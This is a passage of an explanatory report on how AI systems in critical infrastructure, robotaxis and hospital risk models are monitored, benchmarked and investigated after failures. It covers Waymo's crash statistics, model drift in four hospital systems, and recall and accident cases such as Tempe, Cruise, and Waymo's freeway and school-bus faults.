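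Grid operators have good reason to be cautious, because a local failure can become a cascading failure, in which each breakdown overloads the equipment that remains. Suppose three parallel power lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, are carrying 70 each. If a tree brings down one line, the other two have to carry 105 each. Protective switches disconnect them before they are damaged, and the power shifts to lines elsewhere, which may overload in turn. If the three lines had been carrying 60 megawatts each, the remaining two would have carried 90 each and the failure would not have spread.

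An AI that sends 17% more power through the lines could therefore seem successful for months, then cause a blackout when a tree falls on a line. Operators guard against this by keeping enough capacity in reserve to cover the loss of any single major component. An AI that optimises the grid has to treat that reserve as a fixed constraint, because it would otherwise count unused capacity as waste.

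Wrong information can also let a failure spread. In August 2003 a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working without the operators noticing, so they did not realise how serious the problem was while it was still local. The software was conventional, but operators who depend on an AI's summary of the grid could miss a serious problem in the same way.

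CISA and its partners warn that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by linking actions more closely. For example, if many companies use the same model to control their batteries, one unusual price signal could make all the batteries charge at once. A pilot with a single battery wouldn't reveal this. Introducing a system in stages also protects people less than it would in a clinic, because an error in the first region can affect people in regions that haven't adopted the system.

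### When switching off is not safe

A chemical plant can usually shut down a column, at some cost, but a power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. As a last resort, grid operators disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, which can endanger people who use ventilators at home. If an AI fails, the grid has to keep running on ordinary software and human decisions.

A waterworks has more time because its tanks hold a reserve, but if pumping stops for long, pressure falls and dirty water can seep into the pipes. Railways can stop trains, although stopping in a smoke-filled tunnel is dangerous. They also have their own form of separation, in which signalling equipment called an interlocking blocks conflicting routes even if traffic planners request them. An AI that plans traffic can still cause long delays, but a working interlocking should prevent it from sending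 two trains onto the same stretch of track.

CISA and its partners leave the details of a safe state to each sector, but they want every operator to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI. That plan depends on staff who can still do the work manually, and the agencies warn that staff may lose those skills if they rely on AI. They also recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear.

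The Japanese column shows how hard this can be. ENEOS Materials wanted AI partly because the experienced staff who knew how to run the column by hand were retiring. If the AI fails in ten years, the operators on duty may never have controlled the column through a snowstorm. The company could have operators practise on the simulator used to train the AI and run the real column for a few supervised shifts each year.

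## What the records of systems in service show

A pilot lasts weeks or months at one site. Waymo's robotaxis and some hospital risk models have been used in ordinary traffic and patient care for years, long enough for researchers to count crashes and wrong predictions instead of forecasting them. It is hard to find something to compare these counts with, because Waymo chooses where its cars drive and hospitals keep changing their staff, forms and software while a model is running.

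### Waymo's first 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing its crashes in those reports by its own mileage, which no federal rule requires it to publish. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

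| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

These are reductions of 95%, 82% and 82%. The 95% figure is uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes. A fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

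The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. They would have injured pedestrians in 93 crashes, while Waymo did so in seven. But human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes and Waymo had 88, so these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

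Waymo counts a crash regardless of who was at fault, but only if something touched its car. If a robotaxi makes another driver swerve into a tree, Waymo doesn't count the crash. Police records also leave out vehicles that cause a crash without touching anything, so comparing the two is fair, but Waymo's count doesn't include all the harm its cars might cause.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

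The company starts with police crash reports from the counties where it operates and keeps only those involving passenger vehicles on surface streets. It excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, so none of these figures measure how safe the cars are at freeway speeds.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and the mileage figures include every vehicle's miles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles therefore has the same crash rate as each driver, but it would look twice as bad if the human rate were calculated as crashes per mile.

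NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo also corrects the injury benchmark by dividing the number of reported crashes by 0.68. The 32% is a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ from city to city. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

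The last adjustment is for location. If the company divides a city into small areas, and w is the share of Waymo's miles in each area and r the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

$$\text{benchmark} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, the average human drivers would have with that mix of streets. Without this adjustment, the comparison would penalise a company for working on difficult streets, but making it gives the company's researchers a choice that strongly affects the result. Waymo publishes its mileage for each area so that others can repeat the calculation.

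Waymo still can't adjust the comparison with human drivers for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is suited to judging whether robotaxis make today's roads safer, but it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

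The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own researchers carried out the analysis, so it isn't independent, even though it was peer-reviewed.

### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The researchers instead left the human data unchanged and tried to filter the robotaxi data to match. They read the description of each crash that companies reported between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its door. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

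The researchers started with 1,692 reports, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that were not on a public road, were not really crashes or did not involve a vehicle under automated control, which left 736. Only 159 of these, or 22%, seemed worth reporting to the police, even when the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes. Waymo's cars without a human driver accounted for 64.

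Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure for a longer period.

The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers excluded. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample, and counting all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo's rate would equal the human one if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 incidents they left out. The federal data record some police involvement, which allows a rough check. Across all companies, they record it in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the clear cases. If those shares hold for Waymo, the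 police were involved in about 83 of its driverless crashes, and its rate would be 59% below the human one.

Waymo's results varied widely between cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had, but that is too few to rule out either a large improvement or a large deterioration.

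In San Francisco, too, the comparison depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because the IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars work. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate by the IIHS figures and 90% lower by Waymo's later figures. Someone who doubts the location adjustment could reasonably use the 76% figure.

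Both analyses rely on crash descriptions that the companies write. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tested how complete the descriptions are by having a language model read them and comparing its answers with the data fields in the same reports. In 46% of the crashes where a field named a police agency, the description never mentioned the police and the model judged the crash not reportable. For crashes with a deployed airbag, the share was 18%. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by using the data field, but they may still have missed some other serious crashes that the company's account made sound minor.

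Jang's main comparison is between the mix of crashes that automated cars have and the mix that human drivers have. It needs no mileage data, so it covers every company, but it can't show how often a company's cars crash. In the more severe rear-end crashes, human drivers hit another vehicle as often as they were hit, while driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit. Two findings count against the explanation that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause others to run into them. A robotaxi struck from behind was no more likely to be standing still than a human-driven car in the same position, and Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers, though that difference could be due to chance.

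Outsiders can't work out a crash rate for any company except Waymo. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, had 41 reportable crashes without a human driver in the IIHS sample but published no comparable mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the federal database as the only national archive on such vehicles and says it doesn't include miles driven. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but added that the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion" (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and place, which would take very little work compared with reading thousands of crash descriptions.

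### Empty cars, remote helpers and new software

In January 2026, Zipper (2026) reported the doubts of several researchers in the article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. One of them, Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the companies' safety. Waymo pointed to the data it publishes. The IIHS study, which appeared six months later, answers much of the objection, but it had to rely on Waymo's unverified mileage figures.

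Liu also objected that Waymo's cars mostly drive on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, whose author's wife works at Google, replied that the benchmark already covers city streets and that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average. This answers only part of the objection, because in the IIHS data, 20% of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 miles per hour, even with freeways excluded, and none of Waymo's did. Faster crashes injure people more severely, so part of the reduction in serious injuries may come from the choice of roads.

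Waymo's cars carry no passenger for about half of their miles in California, so crashes during those miles can't injure anyone inside the Waymo. Jang estimates that this accounts for 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo and The Argument both answer that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and airbag crashes are also down by 82%. The IIHS data allow a more direct check. Of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and six of those 31 caused a known or possible injury. If they had caused injuries as often as the crashes with passengers did, about 14 would have done so, raising the total number of injury crashes from 21 to 29. Waymo's rate of injury crashes would then be about 66% lower than the human rate, instead of 75%, so empty cars explain some of the benefit but far from all of it.

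Missy Cummings of George Mason University raised the issue of Waymo's remote staff, who help when a car's software can't determine what to do. Waymo replied that an outside auditor had approved its remote assistance programme. The crash record measures the cars and these staff together. This is a fair measure for passengers, who get both, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform without enough help. Cummings noted that the remote staff may have played a role when many Waymo cars stopped in the road during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

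Koopman argued that companies should reset the count after every major software update, a milder version of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument about changed code. For less serious crashes, Waymo can now gather new evidence quickly. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. By the rule of three, 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that a new version has a lower rate of serious crashes than the human benchmark, and the fleet covers that distance in about three and a half weeks. Noticing that a new version is worse than the previous one takes far longer. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, its cars would still have only one serious crash in about 45 million miles, and the company would probably have replaced the update before anyone could detect the increase.

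Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet, such as driving past stopped school buses, which led Waymo to issue a recall in December 2025. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed the 78 most serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that the company could not have prevented most of them. Reviews like this usefully supplement crash counts because they look for causes, but they too depend on the company's descriptions.

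A last objection is that cheap, pleasant robotaxis could lead to more driving and so more crashes. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by over 80% to cancel its benefit. This understates its case, because if each robotaxi mile carries about a fifth of the risk of a human-driven mile, five robotaxi miles would have to replace each human-driven one. The comparison is less favourable to robotaxis if the passengers would otherwise have taken a train or bus.

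### What the record can support about deaths

By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles, and two people had died in crashes that involved one of its cars. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light and killed a passenger in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and a different car then hit and killed the rider. According to Zipper, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, compared with one per 80 million for average American drivers.

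The Argument pointed out that this calculation counts deaths differently for humans and for Waymo. The human figure divides everyone's miles by everyone's deaths, so the vehicles in a crash effectively share a death between them. Raifman's figure attributes each death entirely to Waymo, although one crash involved three vehicles and the other seven. Measured by involvement in fatal crashes, human drivers average one per 56 million miles, slightly worse than Waymo's one per 64 million. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles. That looks far better than the human rate, but one more death could change it completely.

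The newer figures on fatal crashes are still inconclusive. Waymo's comparison includes three serious crashes to June 2026, and any fatal crash would be among them unless the police report was unavailable. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's areas were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles on surface streets. At that rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even if all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, its rate would be half the human rate, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

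The 95% reduction in serious crashes may not apply to deaths. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten serious crashes is fatal, but the ratio for Waymo's cars is very different if both known deaths occurred in its three serious crashes. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in one Arizona town. It found that its software would have avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Simulations by the manufacturer are weak evidence about deaths, for the reasons already given.

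Waymo says that it has too few miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. Even if its cars have caused none, by the rule of three 271 million miles would show only that they cause at most 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used in 2016. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in a little over eight years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. Until then, its record is strong evidence of fewer injuries on city streets and a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is too short to measure the death rate reliably.

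### Four hospital models that declined

A robotaxi company can count crashes as they happen, but a hospital's risk model that goes wrong keeps producing numbers that look just like its earlier ones. Drift is a change in an unaltered system's performance after it enters service. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which the organisation did not retrain them or change their alert thresholds.

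System A made 1.24 million predictions about which patients on the wards would need intensive care within 24 hours. System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used scans to predict whether a patient would have a bad outcome within 30 days. All four met the hospital's criteria before the hospital introduced them.

| System | AUC before introduction | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before introduction | First six months | Later |
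|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The AUC measures discrimination, the model's ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones. Calibration concerns the risks themselves. To measure it, statisticians compare the predicted risk p with the actual share of patients who fall ill, q, by fitting the line

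$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here b is the calibration slope and a is the intercept. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with the high predicted risks too high compared with the low ones.

For System A, the intercept fell from 0.02 to −0.18 and then to −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from the same fitted line, the same prediction from the model came to mean something different over time.

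| Risk that System A stated | Actual risk before introduction | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 46% | 41% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 65% |

Patients with a stated risk of 80% are still in more danger than those at 50%, so this kind of error doesn't affect the ranking or the AUC. But hospitals also use the risk figures themselves. If nurses check more often on anyone with a stated risk above 7%, patients with a stated risk of 5% and a real risk of 8% miss the extra checks. Doctors who learn that a stated risk of 80% is really two in three may also start to take the warnings less seriously.

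In Systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the fall in AUC was small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the decline late. In System D, however, the AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and calibration changed less, so a hospital needs to monitor both.

### Why missing and late data gave the earlier warning

To measure calibration, a hospital has to know what happened to the patients. Finding out took one to three days for System A, up to two weeks for System B and up to eight weeks for System C. The hospital then has to wait for enough cases to see a pattern.

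Missing data can be detected without such a wait, because the computer can already check which inputs are absent and how old the others are when a model makes a prediction. In Systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. If a model treats a missing blood test as normal and the laboratory becomes slower, more of the sickest patients will get a reassuring score, even though neither the patients nor the model has changed.

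Kopanitsa tested how closely such changes were associated with calibration. In System A, when the share of missing inputs was one standard deviation higher, the calibration slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower. The corresponding difference was 0.35 for late data and only 0.05 for changes in patients' age, sex and similar characteristics. The pattern was similar in the other systems, and changes in missing and late data tended to come before or alongside the loss of calibration.

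Outcomes can also mislead once a model is in use, because doctors act on its predictions. If System A's warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the record shows a false alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed this feedback, which can make a useful model look badly calibrated. Missing inputs are less affected because the computer records them before anyone acts on the prediction, but they show only that the data have changed, not whether patients are worse off.

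This is one author's study at one institution, and it needs repeating elsewhere. The systems are anonymous and the data restricted, so others can't easily check the results. Each system supplies only 18 to 24 monthly data points, which makes it hard to separate the effects of six indicators that may be changing together. Kopanitsa therefore describes these effects as associations, not causes. The study also left out systems that the hospital retrained or adjusted, so it shows what happens to models that nobody maintains. It did not measure harm to patients, and it did not test whether an alarm based on missing data would have sounded in time or how often it would have been false.

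### A monitoring programme

Kopanitsa recommends using the data signals as an early warning, confirming the problem later from outcomes, and having a response planned for each step. The study gives no numerical limits, so the ones below are illustrative and assume a model like System A.

| What staff check | How often | What prompts action | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing and late inputs | Daily | Worse than the worst day of the silent trial, two days running | IT staff inspect the data feed |
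| Number of alerts and spread of scores | Weekly | Alerts per 100 patients up or down by a third | The ward's lead clinician looks for a change in patients or practice |
| Predicted against actual events, in bands of low, medium and high risk | Monthly, once outcomes are known | A count outside the expected range | An analyst checks the records, then recalibrates the model if necessary |
| Sensitivity and share of correct alerts, by ward and patient group | Quarterly | Below the level the hospital accepted at introduction | The hospital's AI committee decides whether to keep the model |
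| New forms, laboratory equipment or record software | Before each change | Any effect on an input the model uses | The team tests the model again in silence |

A narrower expected range detects changes sooner but produces more false alarms. If System A's predictions for 1,000 patients in a month add up to 90 transfers to intensive care, the actual number will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 9. A limit of two standard deviations, or 72 to 108 transfers, will produce a false alarm about once every 22 months and take about five months to detect a rise in the true average to 100. A limit of three standard deviations would produce a false alarm only once in 31 years but take more than two years to detect the same rise.

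The wider limit is useful because false alarms add up. A hospital that runs five checks a month on each of 20 models would get four or five false alarms a month with the narrower limit. A sensible rule is to investigate at two standard deviations and to suspend the model at three, or when two separate measures indicate the same problem. The hospital should check the bands separately because errors can cancel out in the total. In the later months, System A's risk estimates were too low for the safest patients and too high for the sickest.

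Someone also has to be able to switch the system off. Kopanitsa argues that clinical, IT and quality staff should share responsibility, not just the developer, because many problems arise from a hospital's own forms and procedures. But when responsibility is shared, each group can easily wait for another to act, so the plan should name one person on every shift, such as the senior clinician on duty, who can suspend the model at once without the vendor's consent. A committee can decide later whether to restart it. Suspending a model on suspicion is reasonable only if the ward has another way to find deteriorating patients, such as the simple scoring charts nurses used before, and staff still know how to use it.

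Many hospitals don't have a programme like this. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reviewed 22 studies relevant to American hospitals and found that these hospitals underuse continuous monitoring and often don't check whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients. By the end of 2025 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised more than 1,451 devices that use AI. It mainly assesses them before they go on sale. Other agencies cover payment, privacy and the software that holds patients' records, and Conteh and colleagues found no single body responsible for a system from approval to retirement.

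The FDA lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes with the original application, so that they can update a model without starting again. This helps when a manufacturer knows that its model needs repair. But a manufacturer may have no way of knowing that one hospital's laboratory has become slower, and a small hospital may have no analyst to notice. Conteh and colleagues count the difference in capacity between hospitals among the main gaps in oversight and call for requirements that hospitals of different sizes can meet. For example, a regional group of hospitals could share one monitoring team, provided each hospital kept the power to switch off its own systems.

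## Accident investigations, incident reports and recalls

A crash rate measures only how often a system fails. To find out why, investigators reconstruct a single case step by step and ask what should have prevented each step. One case can prove that a failure is possible, though not how common it is, and it often reveals a safeguard that was missing, switched off or dependent on the part that failed.

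In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents but can only recommend changes. NHTSA, the road safety agency, can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles.

### The test car in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report describes the sequence of events.

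| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label changes to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The label changes back to "bicycle", now directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
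| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was some 110 metres away when the radar detected her. Hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 25 metres. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

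Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the car only sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle such emergencies, but she had been looking down at her phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road.

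Uber had weakened the other safeguards. A few months earlier, it had cut the staff in each car from two to one. It recorded video of its safety drivers but seldom checked it. It also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving, to stop the two systems from interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17.

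The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division had no safety manager. Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there also contributed. Punishing the driver would have left the next driver in the same position, and the experiments on supervision suggest that many people in that job would eventually have stopped paying attention.

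### The Cruise robotaxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's fallback after a minor collision was to pull the car over, which usually makes sense because it clears the road. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Had it classified the collision correctly, the car would have stayed where it was. One camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. The fallback therefore relied on the same faulty perception it was supposed to compensate for, and nothing checked that the space under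 the car was clear before the car moved again.

Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, so its driving record would probably never have revealed the fault. A single investigation revealed it, and Cruise changed the software in all 950 cars.

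The case also exposed a weakness in incident reporting. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting.

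### Waymo's freeway repairs

Waymo has a far better safety record, but in 2026 it had to fix the same kind of fault several times. The table combines Waymo's filings with press accounts of the latest recall.

| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Limited freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
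| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Limited freeway driving again, then updated the software and recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software again on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramps to planned roadworks, while those in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The causes differed, with the software either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A repair that helped cars recognise planned closures could therefore leave the second fault unfixed.

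The June software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and four days later every driverless car had the new software.

The trouble returned in November. Three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back while crews clear debris or an accident (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*). A driver who has never seen one will usually stay behind the flashing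 lights anyway.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department's spokesperson cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" to workers and vehicles in construction zones (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return. The state has set no date for a decision.

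On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One was for closed freeway lanes. A 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), but three cars entered coned-off lanes three days later. Waymo had not finished a remedy by the end of the month, so the cars stayed off freeways.

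The other recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished that repair on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo calls the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. It describes recalls as a normal part of refining its technology and points to its lower rate of serious crashes. But that rate excludes freeways, so it doesn't measure the danger to road crews working there.

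### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Neither the feature nor the change was obviously dangerous by itself, but together they sometimes caused a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off.

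Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October and installed a repair in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 traffic citations, but no collisions, to the fault. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, saying that the updates had "meaningfully improved" performance, according to Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

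Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the recall. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. The Austin total dates from before the December recall. Before that recall, NHTSA's Topka had asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted.

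The repair did not eliminate the violations, but it could have reduced the number per mile, even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only two months, and Waymo's fleet has driven much further since. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. Later changes may have worked, but police do not issue a citation for every violation.

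NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that passed a school bus on 12 January 2026 after its software had correctly stopped. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

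Five human drivers also passed the same bus, so this mistake isn't unique to machines. But the vehicle had stopped safely, and a wrong answer from the remote assistant, which was meant to be a safeguard, led it to pass the bus illegally. A laboratory test of the repaired software alone would not have caught the assistant's error.

### How to test a repair

The simplest test of a repair is to replay the original incident in a simulator and check that the car now behaves correctly. Engineers have to do this, but a change that fixes the recorded case may fail on a slightly different one, so they also vary the position of the cones, the lighting and the traffic. The August 2025 release shows why they should rerun old tests after every update, even for features they haven't changed. Tests that include the remote staff, with realistic questions and time pressure, would cover failures like the one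 in Austin.

The rule of three can be used to estimate how long a repair must work on the road before it counts as an improvement. Waymo's filing lists 13 freeway entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, or about one every three days. If the entries were independent, about nine days of normal freeway driving without another would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen.

However, the 13 entries happened on only three dates. All the cars run much the same software, so a closure that confuses one will probably confuse the next, and a thousand cars passing it provide little more evidence than one. If each date counts as one event, the required period rises from nine days to 38, and showing a tenfold improvement would take more than a year. These figures are rough, because Waymo limited freeway driving for part of the spring, but they show how easy it is to overestimate the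 evidence a large fleet has collected.

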